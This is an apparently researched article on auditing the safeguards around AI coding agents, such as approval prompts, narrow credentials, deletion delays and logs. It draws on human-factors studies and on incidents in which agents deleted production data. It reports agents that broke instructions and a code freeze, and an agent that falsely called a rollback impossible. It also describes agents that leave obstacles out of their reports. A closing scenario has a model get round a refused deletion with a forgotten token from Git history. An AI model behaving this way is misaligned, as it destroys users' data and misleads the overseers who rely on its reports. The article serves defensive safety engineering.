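The formula also assumes independent tests, and repeated tests often aren't. Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a model resists an attack once, it will probably resist the same attack again. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

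```
effective tests  =  total tests / (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation)
```

The correlation is 0 if runs of the same scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of 0, the 720 clean results support an upper limit of 0.4% on the failure probability. With a correlation of 1, they count as only 72 tests and the limit is about 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 131 tests and the limit is 2.3%.

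Repeated decisions by the same person also can't be treated as independent tests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) collected 960 approval decisions from 80 participants. They warn that treating these decisions as independent would overstate the results' precision, because each person made 12 of them and similar scenarios recurred. Likewise, sending thirty planted requests to one engineer would give little evidence about how that engineer's colleagues would respond.

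A credential check is an extreme case because the provider should give the same answer to the same request every time, so the team learns about as much from one attempt as from 300 identical ones. It would learn more by varying the route, the machine and the way the command refers to the database. Running 300 tests in one afternoon also can't show how often somebody switches the barrier off during the year. The 3/n rule is most useful for barriers whose failures vary from one request to the next, such as an engineer or a classifier.

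### People as barriers

McLeod and Randle report that the Chartered Institute wants every control to have an owner, usually someone other than the person who performs the task. For a barrier that relies on people, the company should also write a human performance standard. This standard covers who is involved, what competence they need, how fast they must act and what counts as success. It also covers how the task is linked to the particular threat and what conditions the surrounding work must meet.

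One example is an alarm that sounds when a load is too heavy for a crane. The driver must understand the alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. The driver must also be able to tell, before lifting anything, whether the alarm is working. Stopping the lift should require no judgment, although deciding how to lower the load safely will require some.

An approval prompt compares badly with this alarm, which sounds only when something is wrong and has only one correct response. The prompt appears for safe commands as well as dangerous ones, so the engineer has to judge each one. A team could replace some of that judgment with a rule that the engineer must say which database the command would affect, and refuse the command if the prompt doesn't show this.

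The institute also says that people should have no incentive to give the barrier low priority. But engineers use agents to save time, so they have that incentive whenever a prompt appears. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Performance standards for people are uncommon even offshore. In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025) report from their work as inspectors for Britain's safety regulator that most companies' management systems did not explain how to design a standard for a safety-critical task or how to check that people met it. They argue that without a standard, part of a barrier may in practice be only a safeguard, in the weaker sense ergonomists give that word.

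### How well people catch bad requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in an early post on auto mode. Neither rate reveals how many bad requests get through, but three experiments measured this directly:

| Experiment | Who decided | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers on a coding task | One per session | 86% |
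| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 24% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 requests | 40% |

The last row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which participants supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Its "bad" requests were actions nobody had asked for, some of them mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but people did worst where bad requests were rarest, as research on visual search would predict. Bad requests are probably even rarer in real work.

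Anthropic's results also show how little a person may add to an automatic check. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would therefore overestimate the combined protection, but only slightly, because the testers caught few commands either way.

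Self-reports of care are more encouraging. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

A reviewer's effort and confidence are also poor evidence that a barrier works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. The overseers ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An engineer's assurance that they always check is therefore no substitute for testing the barrier with a planted request.

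Sometimes nobody has a real chance to check what an agent is about to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or uninformed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

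### Fewer prompts, with more at stake

These results support asking people less often and about more important things. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may be because plans need changing more often. But in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

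Filtering out safe requests also makes dangerous ones a larger share of what the engineer reviews. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, two of them dangerous. If fixed rules can safely approve 980 harmless commands, such as listing files, the engineer sees 20 prompts, and one in ten is dangerous.

The engineer can then spend longer on each prompt. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 16 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33 seconds with one that displayed the user's original restrictions, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, while five would take less than three.

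Most of the improvement in that experiment came from giving people more information. They approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 32.5% when they could also see the exact command, the user's restrictions and a full log of earlier steps. Organising the same facts around the consequences reduced this to 24%, but this further drop could be due to chance. People also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%.

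Yan's experiment suggests that a drop in the number of prompts is not enough to show that a barrier works. Some participants set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. For example, 17 of 29 people with standing rules approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, compared with 12 of 34 without them. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which was too short to show much benefit from reduced fatigue, but the results suggest that people who see fewer prompts won't necessarily scrutinise the remaining ones more closely.

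In 114 of 140 cases, the participants had chosen the rule "ask", which postponed the decision. The few "never" rules blocked every unrequested action they covered. For the example team, the equivalent of a "never" rule is a credential without permission to delete, which makes most deletion prompts unnecessary. The team can then reserve human approval for planned deletions, with a prompt that shows the database's name, how many records it holds and whether anyone could restore them.

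A second engineer could answer that prompt, but their check may not be independent. Primatech's *Issues With Human Safeguards* warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work, and that the checker may trust them and look less closely. The second engineer should therefore identify the database and decide before seeing the first engineer's answer. Anthropic has made automatic review the default for many users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

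## What stopped the harm, or failed to, in agent incidents

Planned tests cover only the commands somebody thought to try. Incidents also test barriers, including some the team had forgotten, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the example team's agent submits a command to delete the production database. An engineer approves it without reading it, and the command fails because the laptop is logged in to the staging account. From the same line in the log, one colleague might conclude that the database was never in danger, and another that the team would have lost it if the laptop had been logged in to production.

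### Five questions about an event

To read an event for barriers, the team can ask:

1. Which barriers were in place, and how did each perform?
2. Which were in place but unused?
3. Which did the team need but not have?
4. What ended the event?
5. Would the same thing end it next time?

In the example, the instruction not to touch production and the approval prompt were in place, and both failed. The deletion delay and the backups were also in place, but the agent never deleted anything, so the event doesn't show whether they would have worked. The team had no credential that blocked deletion. The saved login stopped the agent, but it would do so again only if nobody had logged in to production in the meantime.

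A team that works from its list of barriers tends to skip the last two questions, because the saved login isn't on the list.

### How the UK Airprox Board grades barriers

An airprox is an event in which aircraft come close enough to put their safety in doubt. According to the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox barrier assessment*, the Board grades every British case against the same nine barriers to a mid-air collision. For each barrier, it looks at provision (how far the barrier was available) and application (how well the people involved used it).

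The Board marks a fully effective barrier green, a partly effective one yellow and an ineffective one red. In 2016 it used black for any barrier it couldn't assess or that didn't apply. A year later it replaced black with two marks, one for barriers that were absent and one for barriers that were present but not used. Absent and unused barriers need different remedies. If no air traffic controller covers an area, someone has to provide one, but if a pilot never called an available controller, the pilot may need training.

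A barrier's grades for availability and effect can also differ. If only one of two aircraft carried a collision-warning system, and its pilot saw the warning and turned away in time, the Board would grade the system as partly available but fully effective.

Each barrier also has a fixed weight, which is its share of a perfect defence. Pilots seeing and avoiding each other count for 20% in uncontrolled airspace and 5% in controlled airspace. The Board stresses that these weights are the opinions of a group of experienced pilots and controllers. A team that deploys agents has no such group to ask, so it should probably copy the grades and leave out the weights. It also needs to add a line for any incidental condition that ended the event.

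### What people learn from a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether a barrier or chance prevented the harm. *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses* (Woodier, Burnett and colleagues, 2022) credits the risk researcher Robin Dillon and colleagues with distinguishing between people seeing a near miss as a sign of resilience (they got away with it) and seeing it as a sign of vulnerability (something almost happened).

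How people see a near miss affects what they do next. In experiments published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin asked people to make decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

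These experiments suggest that the wording of an incident note matters, though nobody seems to have repeated them with engineers and AI agents. "The agent tried to delete production and the command failed" sounds like a success. A better note would read, "An engineer approved the deletion of production. The database survived because the laptop was logged in to staging, whereas on Tuesday it was logged in to production."

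Dillon and Tinsley also studied large US airlines with Peter Madsen, using data from 1990 to 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, they found that airlines learned from a near miss only when it fit a category the airline recognised and events in that category were known to have caused accidents before. Airlines may not have used the information from other near misses.

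Many lucky escapes with agents would meet neither condition. Most incident forms have no category for a command that went to the wrong account, and an engineer who sees one may file it as a configuration error or not file it at all. A team could add a category for destructive commands that failed for an unrelated reason.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley illustrate the danger with Southwest Flight 1455, which crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. Investigators concluded that the accident probably wouldn't have happened on a longer runway, in which case the same landing would have looked like another success.

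They also cite a month of surveillance data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

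Atlanta had the most close calls, while Memphis had by far the highest rate, although five events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley ask whether Atlanta's figures reflect a greater danger of collision or more skill at safely keeping aircraft close together. To answer that, someone would have to find out what kept the aircraft apart each time, because the counts alone don't show it.

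The benefits of studying near misses are less certain than safety staff often assume. Woodier and colleagues reviewed 83 papers and conducted 28 interviews in aviation, rail and shipping. They found no clear evidence that focusing on near misses alone makes an industry safer, although near misses can contribute to a wider safety programme. Their interviewees also used the term more narrowly, for cases where a person stepped in and no robust barrier existed. That definition would exclude a case where an expired credential stopped a command, because no one stepped in.

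### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on social media that a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, had deleted a production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should not change anything. The agent then said the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

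The instruction failed and the rollback worked, but the rollback could easily have gone unused because the agent had described it incorrectly. A team should therefore never rely on the agent that caused an incident to identify which barriers remain. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, a barrier that Lemkin's project had lacked.

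### PocketOS: two accounts of one deletion

The PocketOS deletion has two first-hand accounts. The founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the event, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. The cloud provider, Railway, published Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the recovery. Each side had something to defend, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its tools for agents.

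According to both accounts, the agent used a Railway token to delete a volume, the unit of storage that held the database. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. This appears to be a mistake, because Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command, which goes to Railway.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. According to Crane, nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

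Crane was probably wrong that Railway's tokens can't be limited to one environment, but he may have been right that they can't be limited to certain operations. Railway also offers fine-grained permissions for outside apps, but in its account it doesn't mention an ordinary token that can change domains without being able to delete volumes. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, the agent might have been able to delete the database even with a token limited to production.

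Later evidence settles most of the dispute about the data and shows that the popular story, in which the agent destroyed every backup, is wrong. Crane first reported that the agent had deleted the backups along with the volume, and that PocketOS had restored a copy three months old. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post by Crane on 27 April that Railway had "recovered the data (thank God!)". Railway is the only source for the claim that the recovery was complete.

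The table below grades the barriers roughly as the Airprox Board might:

| Barrier | Was it available? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | Yes, though the rule it later quoted was about Git commands | No |
| Narrower token | Partly, and the parties disagree about how far | Not used |
| Confirmation before an API deletion | No | – |
| 48-hour deletion delay | Partly, for deletions through the dashboard | Not used, because the agent called the API |
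| PocketOS's volume backups | Yes, but Railway stored them with the data, according to Crane | No, PocketOS couldn't reach the recent ones |
| Railway's off-site "disaster backups" | Yes, for events such as a fire or hardware failure | Probably, within about three days |

The first row draws on what Crane calls the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken, which it produced when asked to explain itself. The agent wrote the list after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but it is better evidence of what the rules were, because Crane says they match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. The quoted rule forbids destructive commands in Git, the program that records versions of code. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the rule may have been too specific as well as too weak.

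Railway probably recovered the deleted data from its disaster backups. It does not state plainly which copy it used, but 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* links the recovery to these backups. Railway designed them for hardware failures, natural disasters and the loss of a data centre, so any protection they gave against an agent with a valid token was accidental.

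PocketOS could not have counted on the same luck again. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, Crane was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, none of which had been kept as backups. Railway has since extended its deletion delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups, so a designed barrier now protects data that survived by luck in April.

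### A comparison command that erased a database

Antipov's account of the July 2026 loss is based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma can do this with a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the production database's address as the shadow, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared altogether because the files Prisma was rebuilding from were outdated and did not include them.

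A blocklist of words like "delete" or "drop" would have missed this command. An approval prompt might have failed too, since an engineer who reads "diff" expects a harmless comparison. Antipov blames the access as well as the model, because the agent worked directly in production without isolation, a restricted role or manual confirmation. A database role with read-only access to production would have stopped the reset however the command was worded.

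Backups restored part of the data, and the developer found more in other places. The harm was also limited because the site was a personal project that nobody depended on, but the same data loss would have occurred if the setup had run a hospital's appointments.

### 48,000 files and ten earlier successes

A developer alleges that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds of work. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that there is no independent confirmation, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post is gone.

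The developer had asked the agent to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script that deleted the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

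InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, adds that the developer had told the agent not to change the live files. It also reports that this was the last of 11 restoration jobs and that the first ten had gone smoothly. Even if all the jobs were alike, ten successes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. But the jobs may have differed, and if the first ten never involved deleting a folder containing junctions, they did not test this danger.

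Nothing stopped this event. The agent wrote "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something" only after the script had finished. Git might have allowed a recovery, but the script damaged its history, which was in the same project folder. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. Claude Code's built-in sandbox might have confined the script, but on Windows it needs WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

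### A television edit that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had been deleted. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reports that unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server. At that point, TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

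*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but the only evidence against its conclusion is anonymous. The case should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

The analysis of the barriers is the same whoever deleted the edit. A backup failed, but the raw footage survived. The producers could therefore cut the season again, although this delayed the premiere into 2027. They presumably kept the footage because editors work from it, not to protect against losing the edit. If so, it was an incidental condition, and a company that routinely deleted raw footage to save storage would have lost the whole season.

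### The incidents compared

| Incident | Designed barriers that worked | Designed barriers that failed | Incidental conditions that helped | Missing barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 (customer's account) | Rollback | Code freeze | None reported | Separate production database |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | None reported | Written rules, deletion delay, volume backups | Railway's disaster backups (probably); payment records, calendars and emails | Confirmation for API deletions; token limited to domains |
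| Website database, July 2026 (developer's account) | Backups, in part | Backups, in part | Data that survived in other places | Separate test database, restricted role, manual confirmation |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 (alleged) | None reported | Instruction not to change live files, local Git history | None reported | Current remote copy, sandbox |
| Television edit, October 2026 (TV4 denies that AI was involved) | None reported | Backup | Raw footage | Unknown |

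Every incidental condition in the table reduced the damage after a deletion rather than preventing one. This is almost certainly because prevented deletions are less likely to be reported. If an expired credential had stopped the agent at PocketOS, Crane would have had no reason to write about it.

### Why lucky escapes are missing from the record

The example team's calculation gives an idea of how many escapes might lie behind one disaster. With the lucky condition, the team expected 12 attempts a year and one permanent loss in 167 years, or one loss in about 2,000 attempts. Using the same invented probabilities, those attempts would end as follows:

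| Outcome | Attempts | Would outsiders hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer refuses the command | 1,800 | No |
| The engineer approves it, but no usable credential is within reach | 190 | No |
| The agent deletes the database and an engineer restores it | 9 | Perhaps |
| The team permanently loses records | 1 | Probably |

The approval prompt stopped nine commands in ten, but someone who read only about the permanent loss would conclude that approval prompts don't work. The missing credential prevented far more losses than the deletion delay did, but it would not appear in that account. Published accounts of disasters can show that a barrier can fail and how it failed, but not how often it fails.

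Larger collections have the same problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Any such collection leaves out the occasions when agents caused no damage. News coverage may also favour stories about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* mentions TV4's denial, but its headline and opening sentence blame an agent.

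Older industries have this bias too. Woodier and colleagues found that people under-reported near misses in all three transport industries, and that events that caused serious harm attracted more attention and resources. Aviation has tried harder than most to correct this. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others send confidential reports of dangerous events. A pilot who reports a possible violation gets limited immunity and keeps the right to fly. But Tamuz warns that a change in the number of reports does not reliably indicate a change in safety, because reporting is voluntary.

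Collecting the reports is not enough either. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right officials at the aviation regulator, which took no corrective action until after several accidents.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

An engineer may not know that an agent nearly caused harm, whereas a pilot who nearly loses control of an aircraft knows about it. When an agent's dangerous command fails, the error message may go only to the agent, and the engineer may learn of the failure only if the agent mentions it.

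An obstacle the agent ran into may be all that prevented the harm. If the agent reports "clean-up finished" and leaves out that an expired credential blocked one step, nobody learns that the expired credential was protecting the database.

When an agent doesn't report an obstacle, people can also miss an early warning. At PocketOS, the agent ran into a credential mismatch before it deleted the volume. In the September case, the agent found that an existing script could not do the job, then wrote the one that deleted the files. In both cases, if the agent had reported the obstacle immediately, a person could have told it to stop.

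A team can tell its agent to report every refusal, but this depends on the model following the instruction. The software around the agent should keep a separate log, in a place where the agent can't change it. For the failed deletion at the start of this section, the log might contain:

| What to record | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The full command and its intended target | Delete the production database | Whether the command would have done harm if it had succeeded |
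| The route and the name of the credential | Cloud tool, staging login | Which condition made the difference |
| The response of each barrier | The prompt appeared and the engineer approved after two seconds | Which barriers failed and which the command never reached |
| The source and text of the refusal | The provider found no database of that name | What ended the attempt |
| The agent's next actions | It searched two folders for another login | Whether the obstacle sent it down another path |
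| The model and permission mode | Model version, manual approval | Whether later attempts happen under the same conditions |
| The agent's final message | "Clean-up finished" | Whether the agent left out the obstacle |

The log should record the model that was running, which may not be the one the team chose. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an automatic switch to another model may have contributed to the loss.

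A log of only successful changes would contain none of these escapes, so the team has to check that its cloud provider also records refused requests. The team should also count ordinary attempts, as with the taxiways, because ten blocked deletions in 100 commands is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000.

Agents run into obstacles constantly, and most, such as a mistyped file name, are harmless. According to Woodier and colleagues, transport companies can't investigate every near miss, so they study the riskiest in depth and group the rest to look for trends. The example team could have a program pick out refused commands that would have deleted data, sent it outside the company or widened the agent's permissions. For each one, an engineer would ask the five questions and check whether the agent had mentioned the refusal.

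The engineer who approved the deletion in two seconds also has to be willing to talk about it. Tamuz notes that organisations discourage people from disclosing information when they also use the reports for discipline. The log shows that the approval was fast, but only the engineer can explain that it was the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon and that the database's name had scrolled off the screen.

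## Keeping the audit true when models, tools and permissions change

An audit describes a deployment as it was on the day of the audit. A month later, the example team may have connected its agent to a new tool or switched to a newer model, and the engineer who knew why the alert existed may have left. Offshore installations change too, though more slowly, and their operators maintain the barriers for as long as the installation runs.

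### Owners, overrides and reviews

Hauge and Øien suggest a schedule in which each task has an owner. Control-room operators log every override, a maintenance supervisor makes sure the tests are done, and the person responsible for a system regularly compares its failures with the number allowed.

An override switches off a barrier on purpose, usually so that other work can go ahead. The example team does this when an administrator turns off the approval prompt for a Saturday migration. The log entry should record the person, the reason and when the prompt will come back on. If nobody sets a time, the prompt could easily still be off on Monday.

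While a barrier is out of service, Hauge and Øien want staff to ask how critical it is, how soon they can restore it and what could compensate for it in the meantime. An offshore operator might reduce production or find cover for an absent worker. If nothing can compensate, staff have to assess the risk and decide whether to keep producing. The example team could take a fresh backup before the migration and check that it loads. Asking a colleague to watch the terminal would not be enough, so if a backup isn't possible, the team should stop the agent until the prompt is back.

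A barrier can count as impaired before anyone has seen it fail. Hauge and Øien count equipment as impaired when its test is overdue, because its condition is uncertain, and a role as impaired when the person trained for it is unavailable. By that standard, the team's backups are impaired if the team skipped the last restore drill.

After a permanent change to equipment, procedures or staffing, plants also formally review whether their barriers and the barriers' performance requirements need updating. One of Hauge and Øien's sample requirements allows 14 days to update safety-critical procedures after an approved change. An agent could run hundreds of tasks in that time, so a team should finish its review before the change takes effect.

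*LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) reports that many companies have no defined programme for maintaining the plant barriers they count in their risk calculations, and don't audit those barriers effectively. It recommends checking both the barriers and their maintenance records, typically after one year and then every five years.

### The barrier status panel

Norwegian regulations require that offshore staff "be aware of which barriers are not functioning or have been impaired". The regulations don't prescribe a method, but several installations use a barrier status panel, a screen that shows the current state of every safety-critical component.

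On Goliat, a floating production vessel, a panel marks each component green, yellow or red. It automatically collects signals such as fault alarms, manual overrides, overdue repairs and delayed tests from other systems. Under the simplest rule, a barrier function takes the colour of its worst component. When a function shows red, staff can trace it to the component responsible.

The panel can't show whether a barrier meets its performance requirement. A valve that works today may still belong to a type that fails too often, which only shows up in records from many valves over a long period. Norwegian companies therefore also make less frequent checks. At Statoil, now Equinor, experts examined test reports, incident reports and repair backlogs every month or two, graded the technical barriers and displayed the grades on a bow-tie diagram. Some companies carry out more thorough reviews every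 five years, and others every two or three, with visits and interviews, and grade each system from A to F. A companion review covers human factors, including workload, competence and how well the company manages change.

Counting the red lights can be misleading. In an example from Hauge and Øien, the number falls for four months because staff repair many minor components, while a few critical ones fail and the overall risk rises. Users will also stop trusting a panel if nobody promptly corrects its errors.

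The example team could have a script produce a simple panel every morning showing whether the prompt is on for each machine, whether the deletion delay is still 48 hours, when someone last restored a backup and who is on call. But if an engineer copies a production credential into the agent's workspace, the panel will still show no problem.

### Why incidental conditions escape

The panel misses the credential because the team built it from a list of barriers that never included the empty workspace. Change reviews have the same gap because they leave out any condition that isn't tied to an identified barrier function. Hauge and Øien tell companies to consider changes in "internal or external conditions", but only if these could significantly affect the barrier functions that the company has identified.

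Bridges and Casarez write that a safeguard "can be run to failure" if analysts don't count it as an independent protection layer and it doesn't support one that they do count. Their sample worksheet concerns a pipe in which hot liquid could flow backwards and burst a drum. Two check valves in the pipe might prevent this, but nobody inspects or tests them, so the analysts gave them no credit. This policy is a sensible way to spend a maintenance budget, but if both valves seized, the calculated risk would stay the same while the real risk might rise.

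Those valves at least appear on the worksheet. Most of the conditions that protect an agent deployment aren't recorded anywhere, so a reviewer has no reason to ask whether a change would remove them.

Plants track some conditions that aren't barriers. A risk analysis may assume a limit on how many people work in an area or how many hours of welding take place each year. Hauge and Øien's annual review checks whether such assumptions still hold. A team deploying agents can do the same for its incidental conditions if it writes them down.

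### A register of incidental conditions

The remedy is a register that records each incidental condition, the fact it depends on and the change that would end it. Each fact should be specific enough for a person to check. For example, an engineer can check whether any file on the machine contains a working production token, but "the agent is unlikely to find a token" is too vague to check.

For the example deployment, the register might look like this. The last column shows which of the four responses to an incidental condition the team chose.

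| Condition | Fact it depends on | Change that would end it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved cloud login belongs to staging | The last person to log in used the staging account | Anyone logs in to production, for example during an urgent repair | Adopt: check the login before each run |
| The workspace holds no production credential | Engineers remove credentials after repairs, and no tool stores one there | A forgotten credential, or a connector that saves its own | Replace: give the agent a credential that can't delete |
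| Production refuses administrative commands from outside the company network | The laptop is away from the office | The engineer returns to the office or connects remotely | No credit |
| A reporting copy blocks deletion | The analyst still needs the copy, and the agent can't detach it | The analyst finishes, or the provider starts detaching copies automatically | Adopt: the analyst owns it |
| An engineer watches the terminal | Tasks are short and the agent is still unfamiliar | Longer runs, night runs or growing trust | No credit |
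| After a refusal, the agent searches only the current files and then asks for help | The habits of the present model | A model upgrade or a larger token budget | Accept: test again before each upgrade |
| Only one agent runs at a time | Running several costs too much | A lower price or a bigger budget | Accept: recount the attempts if this changes |

The third column makes the register useful in a change review. An engineer who wants to raise the token budget can search the register for "budget" and find two conditions to reconsider, without having to understand the whole audit. The change can still go ahead if the team decides it can do without those conditions.

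Somebody also has to be responsible for the register and remove entries that are no longer true. The last two entries came from asking what the agent does and how often it runs; a search of the provider's settings would not have revealed them. A new entry should be added after each incident in which luck prevented harm.

### When to repeat the audit

Barriers in a plant degrade at different rates. Pitblado, Fisher and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Dynamic Barrier Management* that most barriers that depend on people degrade in less than a year, emergency shutdown systems in one to five years, and relief valves in more than five. Separation distances between a tank and its neighbours protect them for the life of the plant, "provided these are maintained by planning". These are typical values based on consultants' experience, and the paper gives no data to support them.

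Most software barriers are more like the distance than the valve. A deletion delay doesn't corrode, but someone can shorten it in a few seconds, much as a planner can allow a new building beside the tank. Regular retesting suits the engineers who answer prompts, since their attention fades. For the rest, the team also needs to know which events should trigger a new audit:

| Change | What it can undo | What to check first |
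|---|---|---|
| Model upgrade | Protection that came from what the old model couldn't do or didn't try | What the new model does after a refusal |
| New tool or connector | The absence of a route to the database | Where a deletion command would go through the new tool, and which credentials the tool stores |
| Wider credential | A refusal by the provider | Whether the credential can delete an empty database |
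| Faster or cheaper operation | The time people have to step in, and limits on how much the agent attempts | Whether someone can still respond in time |
| Longer unattended runs | Watching, and quick answers to prompts | What the agent does when nobody answers |
| More agents | The low number of attempts | The number of attempts in the logs, and which files the agents share |
| Staff changes | Habits and knowledge that nobody wrote down | Who receives the alert, who owns each barrier and whose login still works |

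Few of these changes call for a complete audit. After adding a connector, for example, the team mainly needs to trace the routes it opens. After several small changes, though, the team should repeat the whole trace, because changes that are harmless separately can create a risk together. A connector might store a production token in a folder the current model never searches, and a later model that searches more widely might find it.

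Faster operation and additional agents belong in the table even if every barrier stays as strong as before. Bridges and Casarez argue that letting the cause of a scenario become more frequent "is no different than" letting a protection layer fail. If the example team ran ten agents instead of one and each behaved like the first, destructive attempts would rise from 12 to 120 a year. In the calculation, that has the same effect as losing an approval prompt that stops nine commands in ten. Bridges and Casarez say companies often overlook this because they don't extract the causes from their risk studies and monitor them.

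### A model upgrade that changes no settings

Suppose an engineer on the example team once accidentally committed a production token to the project's Git repository and deleted it in the next commit. Git keeps old versions, so the token remained in the history, and nobody revoked it. The team's file search covered only current files, so it missed the token.

The agent has its own credential, which can't delete databases. With the old model, the agent would search the current files after a refusal, find nothing and ask an engineer for help. The team then upgrades the model. Comparing the settings before and after shows that only the model's name has changed. The permission rules, the credential and the deletion delay are the same, so a reviewer who asks whether the upgrade changes any barrier will correctly answer no.

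A week later, the agent is repairing a faulty table and decides to rebuild the database from scratch. The provider refuses to delete the existing one. The new model reads the project's history to see how an earlier script connected to production. It needs no approval for this because reading changes nothing. It finds the token and writes a repair script that uses it. The engineer sees a request to run `python3 repair.py` and approves it. The script detaches the reporting copy and deletes the database.

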